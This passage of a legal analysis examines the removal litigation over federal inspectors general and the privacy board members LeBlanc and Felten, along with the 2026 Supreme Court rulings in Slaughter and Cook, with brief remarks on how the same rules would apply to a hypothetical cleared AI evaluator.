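The weak point in Reyes's reasoning is her assumption that Trump could simply remove the plaintiffs again. To do so lawfully, he would have had to give a detailed, case-specific rationale for each of eight people, though he had told reporters that he did not know the inspectors general he had dismissed. Congress would then have had a month to question him. He might have found this easy, especially if courts accepted thin explanations, or he might have decided that some of the removals were not worth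 the trouble. Because Reyes did not order reinstatement, he did not have to decide whether to go through this process or leave the plaintiffs in office.

Courts do enforce procedure in other kinds of cases. A judge may cancel a regulation because an agency skipped the required public comment, even though the agency can then take comments and adopt the same regulation. But cancelling a regulation is easier than returning an official to office against the President's wishes.

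Florida and its allies argued that courts cannot reinstate removed officials at all. They relied on *In re Sawyer* (1888), in which the Supreme Court said that a court of equity, the kind that issues injunctions, has "no jurisdiction over the appointment and removal of public officers". The plaintiffs' request might have avoided this objection, because they wanted an order telling agency heads to stop obstructing them and did not ask the President to appoint anyone. Reyes based her decision on irreparable harm instead. Her reasoning would be easier to distinguish if the official had years left to serve and the President lacked undisputed power to remove them.

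### The harm to Congress and the public

Congress lost more from the missing notice than the inspectors general did. The complaint quotes a 2008 Senate report saying that the 30-day waiting period would "allow for an appropriate dialogue with Congress" about a removal that looked political. By skipping it, Trump denied members the chance to object before the offices changed hands, and no later payment could restore that chance. This looks much more like irreparable harm than the inspectors general's 30 days of lost work, but Congress was not a plaintiff.

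The Senate Democrats who backed the lawsuit told the court that it must reinstate the inspectors general, but they could not seek a remedy of their own through a supporting brief. Suing separately would have been difficult because in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court refused to let individual members sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. A full chamber would have had a better chance, but Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate, and neither chamber joined the case.

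Judges consider the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction, and Reyes had asked about it in March. But plaintiffs must also show that they themselves would suffer irreparable harm, so even a strong public interest in uninterrupted oversight would not have been enough.

An official can therefore remain out of office even after a judge rules that the president violated a procedural protection. Mark Greenblatt, who lost his post at the Interior Department but did not sue, still saw value in the finding. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, he writes, "As a nation of laws, that recognition matters." It might matter to voters, or to a future Congress rewriting the Act.

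There is less sign that it mattered to the administration. CREW's *CIGIE complaint* (2025), a lawsuit published that December by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, alleges that Trump went on to remove other inspectors general without the required notice. Some of those removals may have come before Reyes ruled. If the allegation is accurate, though, the rule did little to restrain him.

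For a cleared AI evaluator, 30 days' notice could matter far more than the month's salary, because it would allow time to finish a test, preserve records of what the system did, and brief congressional staff with the right clearances. An evaluator who could show that specific test data would disappear might have a stronger claim of irreparable harm than the eight inspectors general, whose offices kept working without them. But the evaluator would have to go to court within days, probably without the documents needed to prove the claim.

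## The privacy board members in court, 2025: a statute that does not mention removal

Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the three Democrats whom President Trump removed from the privacy board, sued on February 24, 2025. They argued that Trump could not remove them without cause, a broader claim than the inspectors general made. But the board's statute has no clause about removal, so a court had to decide whether Congress had tried to protect the board's members before it could consider whether Congress had the power to do so.

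The case moved quickly at first. Both sides agreed to go straight to summary judgment, in which a judge applies the law to facts that nobody seriously disputes. Judge Reggie Walton heard argument on April 30 and ruled on May 21, 86 days after the complaint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

### The 2004 and 2007 texts

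Congress set up the first privacy board in 2004. Lanny Davis, one of its members, resigned in 2007 over its lack of independence, after the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report to Congress, including deleting a passage on anti-terrorism programmes. He told a House subcommittee that July that it "simply was not possible to have independent oversight" while the White House treated members as its own staff. Congress rewrote the statute the following month. Walton compares the two versions in detail in his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

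| | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Executive Office of the President | Independent agency within the executive branch |
| Supervision | "Under the general supervision of the President" | No such clause |
| Tenure | Members serve "at the pleasure of the President" | Six-year terms, with no clause on removal |
| Senate approval | Chair and vice chair only | All five members |
| Party balance | No rule | No more than three members from one party |
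| Reports to Congress | At least once a year | At least twice a year, including minority views and advice the executive branch rejected |
| Subpoenas | None, but the board could ask the Attorney General for help | None, but the Attorney General must issue one on request or explain why not |

LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress removed the "at the pleasure" clause because a board whose members the President could dismiss at will had failed. If members still served at the President's pleasure, they argued, the deletion would have changed nothing. They also relied on the new wording that each member "shall serve" a six-year term, which makes no exception for a president who wants to replace a member.

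The Justice Department relied on a different presumption, the Supreme Court's long-held rule that the power to appoint an officer includes the power to remove him unless Congress provides otherwise. On that view, the 2004 clause only stated the default, which still applied without it. The department added that Congress had replaced the whole section in 2007 rather than striking individual lines, so a court should not read much into one missing sentence. It also objected that a ban on removal inferred from silence would have no exceptions, so board members guilty of serious misconduct would be better protected from removal than officials with an ordinary for-cause clause. LeBlanc and Felten replied that a court could read in the usual exception for cause.

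The Davis episode makes it hard to believe that Congress was content to leave the White House in control. But Congress could have protected board members from removal in one sentence, as the House voted to do for inspectors general at around the same time with an explicit for-cause clause. The statute's text doesn't show why Congress left this out. Members may have assumed that fixed terms on an independent board already implied protection, as courts had assumed for other agencies. They may also have lacked the votes or wanted to avoid a fight with President Bush.

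### Judge Walton's ruling

Walton, whom George W. Bush had appointed, was bound by *Severino v. Biden* (2023). In that case the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld President Biden's removal of a council member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures. Under *Severino*, Congress can restrict removal either in the plain text of a statute or by giving a body a structure and function incompatible with at-will removal.

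LeBlanc and Felten lost their argument from the plain text. The Supreme Court requires a "specific provision" to restrict removal, and Walton did not find one in the 2007 changes to the statute, even taken together. Since *Parsons v. United States* (1897), which let the President remove a U.S. attorney before the end of a four-year term, courts have treated a fixed term as a limit on how long an officer may serve, not a guarantee of that long in office. The word "independent" gave the two men little help, because it can mean independent of other agencies rather than of the President. Walton also thought it counted against them that Congress had revised the text without adding a protection against removal.

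The board members won because of the privacy board's structure and function, which Walton compared with those of the Administrative Conference. The conference has between 75 and 101 members, about half of them executive branch officials. Its outside members are unpaid and serve three-year terms, so none can outlast a president. The privacy board has five paid members who may not hold another federal job, and their six-year terms are longer than a presidential term. The conference mostly helps agencies with their own procedures, while the privacy board must tell Congress when the executive branch rejects its advice.

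The board also has to criticise the officials it reviews. In its 2023 report on Section 702 surveillance, the majority recommended that a court approve each search for an American's communications. Beth Williams, the one member Trump kept, disagreed. Walton concluded that members could not do this work properly if the President could dismiss them for it.

The government's best reply was that inspectors general also criticise the executive branch, and Congress lets the President remove them. Walton answered that an inspector general works under the general supervision of an agency head, while the board does not. That difference is real, but it does not fully answer the government's argument. Congress evidently believed that an official could do useful oversight without protection from removal, so the need for candour cannot by itself prove that it meant to protect the board. The board's party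 balance, long terms and separation from the White House are stronger evidence when taken together. Walton had just found most of that evidence insufficient under the statute's plain text. *Severino* allowed him to consider it again under the second test, but the outcome then depended heavily on how much a judge was willing to infer.

Walton then had to decide whether the protection he had found was constitutional. *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law in May 2025, and he thought the board resembled the Federal Trade Commission as the Supreme Court had described it in 1935. The government argued that the board exercised executive power by advising the President, seeking subpoenas and coordinating agencies' privacy officers. Walton noted that the board could not issue subpoenas itself, make rules, decide claims or punish anyone.

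The government had also asked the judge to choose the reading that avoided a constitutional problem. He declined, because courts do that only when a statute is unclear and he considered Congress's intent clear. That was a bold conclusion, because the statute does not mention removal. A judge who thought the statute only suggested that intent would have had good reason to side with the government.

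### The order of May 21

Walton declared the removals void and ordered Williams, the board and its executive director, and Trent Morse of the White House personnel office to treat LeBlanc and Felten as members. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reported that day that the injunction did not bind the President. Walton followed a D.C. Circuit decision, *Swan v. Clinton* (1996), which allows a court to restore an official in practice by directing the President's subordinates. He wrote that mandamus would be appropriate if an appeals court found an injunction unavailable.

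Walton also found irreparable harm, which Judge Reyes did not find for the inspectors general four months later. In his view, LeBlanc and Felten were harmed because they could not do the job to which the Senate had confirmed them, and because the board could not function properly without a quorum. He did not think their lost pay was serious enough to count. They had dropped a claim for up to $10,000 in back pay, because part-time members are paid only for days they work. LeBlanc also had 32 months left in his term, much longer than the 30 days at issue for the inspectors general.

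The case was more urgent because Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, and the two men's unfinished report was meant to inform Congress's debate over renewing it. The government answered that the board had published a report of about 300 pages on Section 702 in 2023 and needed only a short update. Walton disagreed because Congress had widened the surveillance power in 2024.

### The appeals court suspends the order

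On May 22, the day after Walton ruled, the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Wilcox* suspended orders reinstating members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Court thought that letting a removed officer keep exercising executive power would harm the government more than losing the job would harm an unlawfully removed officer.

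The government appealed and asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for a stay pending appeal. Walton refused on May 29, pointing out that the Supreme Court had acted in *Wilcox* because the boards there probably exercised "considerable executive power". The privacy board could only make recommendations, which Congress and the executive branch were free to ignore. If LeBlanc and Felten came back and later lost, nobody would have to reverse a ruling or return any money.

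A panel of three Trump appointees, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Justin Walker, granted the stay on July 1, 41 days after Walton's order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) is a three-page order based on the judges' prediction of who will probably win, and it does not decide the appeal. The judges classed board members as principal officers because they report to nobody except the President. Such officers generally serve at his pleasure unless a statute restricts removal in "very clear and explicit language", and the board's statute had no such language. The panel took that phrase from *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, which the Supreme Court had decided four days earlier, so Walton could not have considered it.

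The panel accepted that courts sometimes infer protection from removal, but only for bodies that decide cases. The War Claims Commission, which the Supreme Court protected in *Wiener*, ruled on individual claims for compensation, whereas the privacy board analyses programmes and gives advice. Walton had already rejected this argument when he refused the stay, partly because the government had not made it before he ruled. He also thought a five-member expert board was different from the customs appraiser and the single-director agency in the precedents behind the argument.

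This limit has some support in the Supreme Court's recent decisions, but the panel's order does not mention a 1993 opinion of its own court, the D.C. Circuit, that weighs against the limit. The court thought it "likely correct" that the President needed cause to remove members of the Federal Election Commission, which mainly enforces campaign finance law, although their statute did not say so either. The remark was tentative, and the panel could reasonably have thought that later Supreme Court cases had overtaken it. Still, it suggests that when Congress rewrote the privacy board's statute in 2007, it could have expected courts to infer protection against removal without cause.

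Courts that infer removal protection only for bodies that decide cases will not infer it for the privacy board, which can only investigate and advise. They will not do so even though the board had almost no executive power, and under *Humphrey's Executor* Congress had the best constitutional case for protecting such bodies. A cleared AI evaluator who tests systems and reports the results would have the same problem. On the panel's reading, a fixed term, technical qualifications and the word "independent" in the statute would not protect the evaluator from removal. Congress would have to state the protection explicitly, and a court would then have to uphold it.

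On harm, the panel wrote that forcing the President to work with a principal officer he has removed interferes with his power to supervise the executive branch. It saw no reason to treat the privacy board differently from the two boards in *Wilcox*, but it did not address the reason Walton had given, which was the privacy board's lack of power. Its reply to the argument about losing a quorum was better, because the officials in *Wilcox* had made a similar argument and the Supreme Court had suspended their reinstatement anyway.

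LeBlanc and Felten asked the full appeals court to intervene. Eleven judges considered the request, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), and the court denied it on July 18. Presidents Obama and Biden had appointed seven of the eleven. The full court had sided with the removed officials in *Wilcox* in April, but the Supreme Court suspended their reinstatement the next month. Some of the judges may have doubted that a second attempt would fare better. The denial left the stay in place but did not settle what the statute means.

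### The briefs on appeal

The appeal drew outside briefs on both sides. Twenty states, including Florida, and the Arizona Legislature supported the government in August. Florida had also supported the government in the inspectors general's case, where it made an argument about accountability to voters. That argument fits the privacy board no better than it fit the inspectors general, since neither regulates anyone. It still has some force, because the board can see records across the executive branch and the public cannot easily judge how members use that access.

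The eleven members of Congress who filed through the Brennan Center for Justice in September rely on the board's reports when they write surveillance law. They argued that they could no longer trust those reports if the President could remove board members at will. They also warned that a president could dismiss board members until the board lost its quorum, as had happened in January.

This is good evidence of the board's value to Congress but weaker evidence of what the statute means. Eleven legislators writing in 2025 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2007, and the Justice Department could fairly reply that Congress remained free to add a for-cause clause. The brief also shows a tension in the board's design. The legislators want the board inside the executive branch, so that it has access to secrets, but beyond the President's control. The government sees the board's place in the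 executive branch as the reason the President must be able to supervise it.

The law professor Swire argued that the board resembled the bodies whose members courts had protected from removal. He wrote that it "stands in judgment of the Executive Branch", because it establishes classified facts and gives legal opinions on them. The comparison with a court is only partly convincing, because the board's finding against the phone records programme was not binding, while the War Claims Commission decided whether people got paid.

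He also argued from the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Courts judge foreign intelligence surveillance by whether it is reasonable in all the circumstances, and those circumstances change as the technology and the targets do. He thinks this calls for continual independent review. That is a good reason to have a board, but a court can consider regular review necessary without concluding that Congress restricted the removal of the reviewers.

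Swire's most awkward point for the government was that American officials had stressed the board's independence when negotiating with the European Union over transfers of personal data. He says those transfers support trillions of dollars in annual trade. The government was now telling a court that the President could dismiss the members whenever he liked. The officials' later assurances cannot prove what Congress meant in 2007, and a board may be free from day-to-day direction even if its members lack protection from removal. But the European officials who accepted those assurances may have understood independence to mean more than freedom from day-to-day direction.

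By the autumn of 2025, the Justice Department had the stronger reading of the statute, mainly because the Supreme Court was requiring increasingly clear language from Congress. LeBlanc and Felten better explained why Congress had rewritten the law. Walton gave that history a great deal of weight, but the panel did not discuss it in its order.

### Terms that expire during the appeal

The D.C. Circuit had scheduled argument in LeBlanc and Felten's appeal for October 28, 2025. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Federal Trade Commission case, the D.C. Circuit took the appeal off its calendar until that case was decided. Argument is now due in November 2026.

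The delay effectively ended Felten's chance of returning to the board. His term had run out on January 29, 2025, so a court could at most have restored him to holdover service until January 29, 2026. Walton's order did not extend that date to make up for an unlawful removal. An argument in October would have left the judges three months to rule in time. By November 2026 the date will be more than nine months past, and no court can order the board to treat him as a current member.

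A claim for money might have kept Felten's part of the case alive, but he and LeBlanc had dropped theirs in March 2025. That probably helped them at the time, because an injunction is harder to get when back pay would compensate the plaintiff. But once his right to the office had expired, Felten had little left to win except a declaration that Trump had broken the law, and a court may dismiss a claim as moot when its ruling would no longer affect the parties.

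Walton relied on *Berry v. Reagan*, a 1983 decision in which a judge found irreparable harm after President Reagan removed members of the Commission on Civil Rights and left it without a quorum. The commission was due to expire, and the appeals court vacated the decision as moot the same year.

LeBlanc has more time, because his term runs to January 29, 2028, with a possible holdover year after that. He had almost 31 months left when the panel granted the stay. He will have less than 15 by the November 2026 argument, and the losing side can still ask the Supreme Court to review the result. The government can keep him off the board without winning the appeal if the stay lasts until his term and any holdover year end.

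## The Supreme Court's 2026 removal rulings and the return of both cases

Both lawsuits had been waiting for the Supreme Court, which ruled on June 29, 2026, in two cases about other officials President Trump had tried to remove. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that Congress could not stop the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. In *Trump v. Cook*, it let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she challenged her removal. Lawyers now have to argue about how far the two rulings apply to inspectors general and the privacy board, because those offices mainly examine the government itself, while the FTC and the Federal Reserve regulate businesses.

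### The majority's reasoning in Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He accused them of none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in district court because the Supreme Court had upheld the same clause in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

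In his majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one President and tells him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Nobody can do that alone, so officers use the President's power on his behalf. If he cannot dismiss an officer who uses it badly, somebody else controls part of the executive branch, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible for that part. Roberts concludes that the power to remove such officers is part of the executive power, so Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the power to grant pardons.

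The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, so Roberts relies heavily on what the First Congress did in 1789. The House's draft bill for a Department of Foreign Affairs made the secretary "removable by the President". James Madison and his allies persuaded members to replace those words with a clause that assumed the President already had the power, because the original wording might suggest that Congress was granting it. Roberts treats this as a settled reading of the Constitution, which early presidents accepted and *Myers* confirmed in 1926.

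That left *Humphrey's Executor*, in which the Court had said that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". Roberts calls this view of the commission almost fictional, even for 1935. He identifies three kinds of executive power that it has today:

- It writes rules with the force of law, including rules on which business practices are unfair or deceptive.
- It decides cases against companies in-house, and can order them to comply, on pain of penalties, before a court has heard the case.
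- It sues private parties in federal court. A case against Amazon ended in a $2.5 billion judgment in September 2025.

The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which Roberts describes as "a result in search of a rationale". Congress had relied on the decision for decades when designing agencies, but he gives that no weight, because no branch can acquire another's power by holding it for a long time. He preserves only the principle that an agency that exercises no executive power at all "need not fall within the rule of Presidential removal".

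### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, makes her strongest argument from precedent. A unanimous Court had upheld this clause, and Congress then created dozens of agencies with similar ones. The FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions, so she does not think its later growth explains the new result. Six years earlier, in *Seila Law*, Roberts had suggested that Congress could cure the defect in a single-director agency by giving it several members, like the FTC. Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh joined him in that suggestion, and all three later voted to strike down the FTC's protection.

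Sotomayor also argues that the Constitution's silence on removal leaves the matter to Congress. She sees little support for complete presidential control of every office in a document that lets Congress create offices and lets the Senate block appointments. Parliament often restricted the English king's power to dismiss senior officials, and she finds no evidence that the Framers wanted a president to have more power than the king. In her view, the House debated in 1789 whether the President could remove a secretary at all, and never decided whether Congress could limit that power. Congress began setting limits for multimember commissions in 1887, and presidents of very different politics signed the laws.

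Roberts answers that if the President holds a power without a grant from Congress, Congress cannot take it away. Long practice did not save the legislative veto either, which the Court rejected in 1983 after Congress had adopted nearly 300 such provisions over 50 years. His best point is that the dissenters defend the result in *Humphrey's Executor* but not its reasoning, since they do not claim that the FTC exercises no executive power. They are also vague about where Congress would have to stop. If it can protect the FTC's members whenever that seems reasonable, Roberts asks, why not the heads of the Commerce Department or the Environmental Protection Agency?

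The dissenters have the better case on precedent, and the evidence from 1789 is more ambiguous than Roberts allows. But their position's lack of a clear limit is a weakness. Sotomayor offers a narrower solution for the FTC, which is to strike down any powers Congress should not have given it and keep its members' protection from removal. That approach would suit the privacy board well because the board has no such powers.

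### Why Lisa Cook kept her post

Cook's case began when Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, asked the Justice Department to investigate her and others over alleged mortgage fraud, though no investigation appears to have moved forward, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*. In September 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that Trump had probably violated Cook's right to due process by trying to remove her without notice or a hearing. Cobb also thought that conduct from before Cook took office was probably not sufficient cause to remove her. A divided appeals court left Cobb's order in place, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend it.

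The Court refused by five votes to four. Roberts wrote the opinion, which Kavanaugh, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the majority thought the government was unlikely to win because Trump had neither told Cook his reason nor given her a chance to respond, both of which the Federal Reserve Act required.

The majority reasoned that Congress could impose that requirement because the Federal Reserve has an unusual history. The First and Second Banks of the United States influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades without being under the President's full control. Roberts said an era of "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country gave up on an independent bank, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026). Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

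The exception is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter* because the Federal Reserve also supervises private banks, which looks much like the FTC's work. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that concurring and dissenting justices asked how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors are protected from removal. Roberts can at least say he used the same method in both cases, since each time he asked what the early Congresses had accepted.

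That method is of little help to a modern watchdog. The Comptroller of the Treasury, an early official with a comparable job, settled the government's accounts. Madison said in 1789 that there might be strong reasons for such an officer not to serve at the executive's pleasure. But Roberts points out in *Slaughter* that Madison actually proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President".

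### What the Court left open

Roberts wrote that the Court did not have to define the limits of executive power, because the FTC was so clearly inside them. The rulings leave several questions undecided:

- whether a body that only investigates and reports exercises executive power
- whether any function besides monetary policy has a history that would justify an exception
- whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, which are not part of the ordinary judiciary
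- whether for-cause protection is still valid for inferior officers and civil servants
- whether a court can reinstate an official whom the President has removed unlawfully

Jones Day thinks *Slaughter* "opens the door" to arguments that the President can also remove inferior officers and civil servants. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of Roberts's opinion except the part that discusses investigative bodies and the Federal Reserve. Five justices joined that part, so it still has a majority.

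### Whether a duty to notify Congress restricts removal

The inspectors general never had for-cause protection, so the Court did not strike down anything they relied on. Their case depends on whether Congress can make the President explain a removal and wait 30 days before carrying it out.

Much in *Slaughter* supports the government. Roberts quotes Madison's view that Congress has "no right to diminish or modify" the removal power, and a compulsory delay seems to modify it. Roberts puts removal in the same category as pardons, and most lawyers would probably object to a law that made the President send Congress his reasons and wait 30 days before each pardon. Slaughter's lawyers proposed that Congress could reasonably allow removal only "for certain causes and through certain processes", but the majority rejected that test. Roberts also wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the President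 with people "with whom he cannot work".

But the notice-and-reasons rule restricts removal much less than the laws in *Slaughter* and *Myers* did, since a president who follows it can still remove any inspector general for any reason. Roberts rejected Slaughter's test because it would have let Congress take whole departments out of the president's control, which Congress cannot do by requiring only that the president send a letter and wait a month.

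The inspectors general can also use the majority's main argument. Roberts wants the President to control his officers so that the public knows whom to blame, and he quotes Alexander Hamilton on the people's "opportunity of discovering" misconduct by those they trust. A president who must give his reasons in writing is easier to hold responsible than one who sends a two-sentence email about changing priorities.

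Inspectors general may also come under the exception in *Morrison v. Olson*, which the Court did not overrule, if they are inferior officers. If Congress can require cause before the President dismisses such an officer, it can presumably require a letter. This argument is strongest for Robert Storch, because the Defense Secretary could halt some of his inquiries. However, the exception may not last.

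*Cook* is a mixed precedent for the inspectors general. The Court enforced a procedure against the President even though he could presumably go back and give Cook notice and a hearing. This is in tension with Judge Reyes's view that reinstating the inspectors general would achieve little because Trump could repeat the removals properly. But Cook had a right to keep her job unless the President had cause to remove her, and a hearing would help her defend that right. An inspector general has no such right, and the required notice goes to Congress. Cook also obtained an injunction that kept her in place, whereas agencies had locked the inspectors general out of their offices before they could sue.

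The rule may be easier to defend if a court considers its two parts separately. A duty to explain a removal barely affects the President's control, and for the Act's first 30 years Congress required nothing more. The waiting period is more vulnerable because it keeps an official in office against the President's wishes. Roberts notes in *Slaughter* that the Court usually strikes only the invalid part of a statute, so a judge could remove the delay and keep the duty to give reasons. But Congress put both requirements in one sentence, and a judge might hesitate to rewrite it.

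### The inspectors general's case since June 2026

In September 2025, Reyes refused to reinstate the inspectors general but put off deciding their claim for money until the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*. Both sides filed a joint report on July 13, 2026, 14 days after that ruling, as she had ordered. On July 20 she told them to prepare for motions for summary judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Each side had until August 3 to request a conference about its planned motion and until August 10 to answer the other's request. They were to arrange the conference for the week of August 24 and submit full written arguments afterward.

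The schedule suggests that the plaintiffs did not treat *Slaughter* as the end of their case. A claim for money is also a traditional way to test whether a removal was legal. Frank Myers, the postmaster whose dismissal led to the 1926 decision, sued for back pay, and so did the executor of William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whom President Roosevelt dismissed. Both cases produced rulings on the President's removal power, though neither could put anyone back in office.

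Reyes can no longer avoid the constitutional question as easily as she did in 2025, when she assumed the Act was valid and denied reinstatement because she found too little harm. To award back pay, she would have to decide that Congress could impose the notice-and-reasons rule, or at least the part whose violation cost the plaintiffs their salaries.

Separating the two parts of the rule would hurt the plaintiffs, because their clearest financial loss is pay for the 30-day waiting period they should have had. If Reyes upheld the duty to give reasons but struck down the waiting period, Trump would still have broken the law, but the plaintiffs would struggle to show that his failure to give reasons had caused them any loss. A ruling that a removal without reasons has no legal effect would help them more, but it would raise a more serious constitutional question, because a missing letter would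 then invalidate the President's decision.

### Whether reviewing and advising is executive power

The privacy board's best argument comes from the part of *Slaughter* that Thomas would not join. Roberts contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". He accepts that the latter may be "merely in aid of the legislative function of Congress", a phrase from *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 decision on the Federal Election Commission. The board investigates and informs, but it has none of the three powers that made the FTC executive, and the President can ignore everything it recommends.

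Roberts's concern about accountability is also less pressing for such a board. A report that a surveillance programme is unlawful may even help voters decide whether to blame the President for it.

The government can answer that Congress placed the board inside the executive branch. The surviving part of *Humphrey's Executor* concerns bodies that exercise no executive power, and the 1935 Court described the FTC as having "no place in the executive department". Roberts says that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". The privacy board closely resembles an agency foisted on the President, because he appoints its members and it advises his agencies on their policies and reads their classified files.

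Supervising how agencies follow the law is arguably also part of the President's job, because he must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Someone who checks this from inside the executive branch could be doing it on his behalf. The government might add that the Framers considered giving the President a council and decided against it, partly because they feared it would obstruct him. But that fear applies much less to a board whose advice he can ignore than to a council whose consent he would have needed.

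Roberts calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive" in one passage and accepts in another that some investigations merely assist Congress. The two passages are compatible if an investigation's purpose determines whether it is executive. The FTC investigates companies to enforce the law against them, while the privacy board examines agencies to report on them. But Roberts's examples of congressionally chartered bodies that may lack executive power include the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, which have little in common with a federal agency that handles secrets.

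The privacy board has the better argument about its reports to Congress, because they leave every decision to others. Its advice to agencies is harder to classify. A judge would probably find no executive power by looking only at what the board can force people to do, but could easily side with the President after considering where Congress put the board and whom it advises.

The same reasoning would apply to a cleared AI evaluator. An office that tested a classified system and reported the results to Congress could argue that it was only gathering information. If the office could also block the system's deployment, it would be helping to decide how the armed forces operate, and few judges would see that as assisting Congress. The power to block deployment would make the evaluator hard to ignore, but it would also make the evaluator much harder to protect from removal. Even an evaluator without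 that power might face more resistance than the privacy board, because the President commands the armed forces, and *Slaughter* did not involve that role.

### The privacy board appeal returns

The D.C. Circuit put the appeal in Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten's case on hold on October 1, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The court was waiting for the decision in *Slaughter*, which has now been issued, so the appeal can go ahead. Judge Walton's order reinstating the two men will have no effect during the appeal unless the judges lift the stay they granted in July 2025.

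When the D.C. Circuit granted the stay, it described the appeal as a dispute over whether Congress had restricted removal at all. If the judges conclude that the board's statute does not protect its members from removal, Trump wins and the judges do not need to decide the constitutional question of whether the board exercises executive power.

*Slaughter* also gives the government a new argument about the board's statute, although the FTC's law had an explicit removal clause and the board's has none. LeBlanc and Felten rely on Congress's 2007 deletion of the words "at the pleasure of the President." The First Congress also deleted words about the President's power to remove an officer, and Roberts takes that deletion as proof that the President had the power anyway. The government can argue that the 2007 deletion likewise left the President's removal power unchanged.

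The comparison between the 1789 and 2007 deletions is clever but incomplete. In 1789 the members who wanted to delete the removal language explained why, and the House replaced it with a clause that assumed the President could remove the secretary. In 2007 Congress was responding to a board member's resignation over White House interference, and it made the board an independent agency at the same time. The history of the 2007 deletion suggests that Congress wanted less presidential control.

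Roberts also treats officials with fixed terms as removable before those terms end, which weakens the argument that the board members' six-year terms protect them from removal. He describes the commission in *Wiener*, the Court's main example of removal protection without a written clause, as "solely adjudicatory". The stay panel had made a similar distinction when it declined to infer protection for a board that only reviews and advises.

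LeBlanc and Felten can find some support in Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence. Gorsuch observes that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission also lack written removal protection, and that this had "generally proved no bar to their independence until today". If so, Congress could reasonably have expected in 2007 that a multimember board with fixed terms would be independent without a removal clause. But Gorsuch was describing past practice, and the words "until today" suggest that he thinks it has ended.

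The loss of *Humphrey's Executor* also makes the statutory argument harder to win. When Walton declined to adopt the reading that avoided a constitutional problem, a Supreme Court precedent supported the board's protection. The appeals judges have no such precedent, so if they find the statute at all doubtful, they have good reason to adopt the government's reading.

The government is therefore more likely to win, probably on the statute, which would leave the status of pure oversight undecided. If LeBlanc won, the government would almost certainly ask the Supreme Court to intervene. The three *Slaughter* dissenters would probably support him, but he would need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the obvious candidates because they alone were in the majority in both *Slaughter* and *Cook*. They would have to accept either that a board created in this century deserves an exception or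 that the board never exercised the President's power.

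## The privacy board without a quorum, 2025 to 2026

The privacy board carried on with its staff and one member, the Republican Beth Williams, while the courts considered whether President Trump could remove its Democratic members. It could no longer vote, open an investigation or publish a report in its own name. But it still had access to classified files, and in April 2026 its staff produced a report on warrantless surveillance that intelligence agencies circulated while Congress debated renewing the programme.

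### How few removals it takes

The board's statute sets the quorum at three, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary. A president who wants to stop the board from acting therefore has to remove enough members to leave only two.

| Members sitting | Removals needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | The privacy board when full, as it last was in December 2023 |
| 4 | 2 | The privacy board on January 20, 2025 |
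| 3 | 1 | The privacy board after January 29, 2025, if Trump had dismissed nobody |

Trump removed three members, one more than he needed to end the quorum. A full board would have required three removals, but the fifth seat had been empty since Richard DiZinno left in December 2023, according to PCLOB's *Board Members*. The vacancy made no difference, because removing the three Democrats would have left even a full board with only two members. If Trump had waited a week for Sharon Bradford Franklin's time on the board to run out, he could have ended the quorum by dismissing one other member.

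The National Labor Relations Board also has five seats and a quorum of three. It lost its quorum after a single dismissal, when Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, as The National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) explains.

If the president's party held three seats on a full privacy board, he could remove the two minority members and still have a quorum of three, all from his own party. The statute limits each party to three seats but does not require anyone from another party to be present. The remaining members could open investigations and issue reports with the board's full authority, without the colleagues most likely to dissent. Trump did not have this option in January 2025 because Democrats held three of the four occupied seats.

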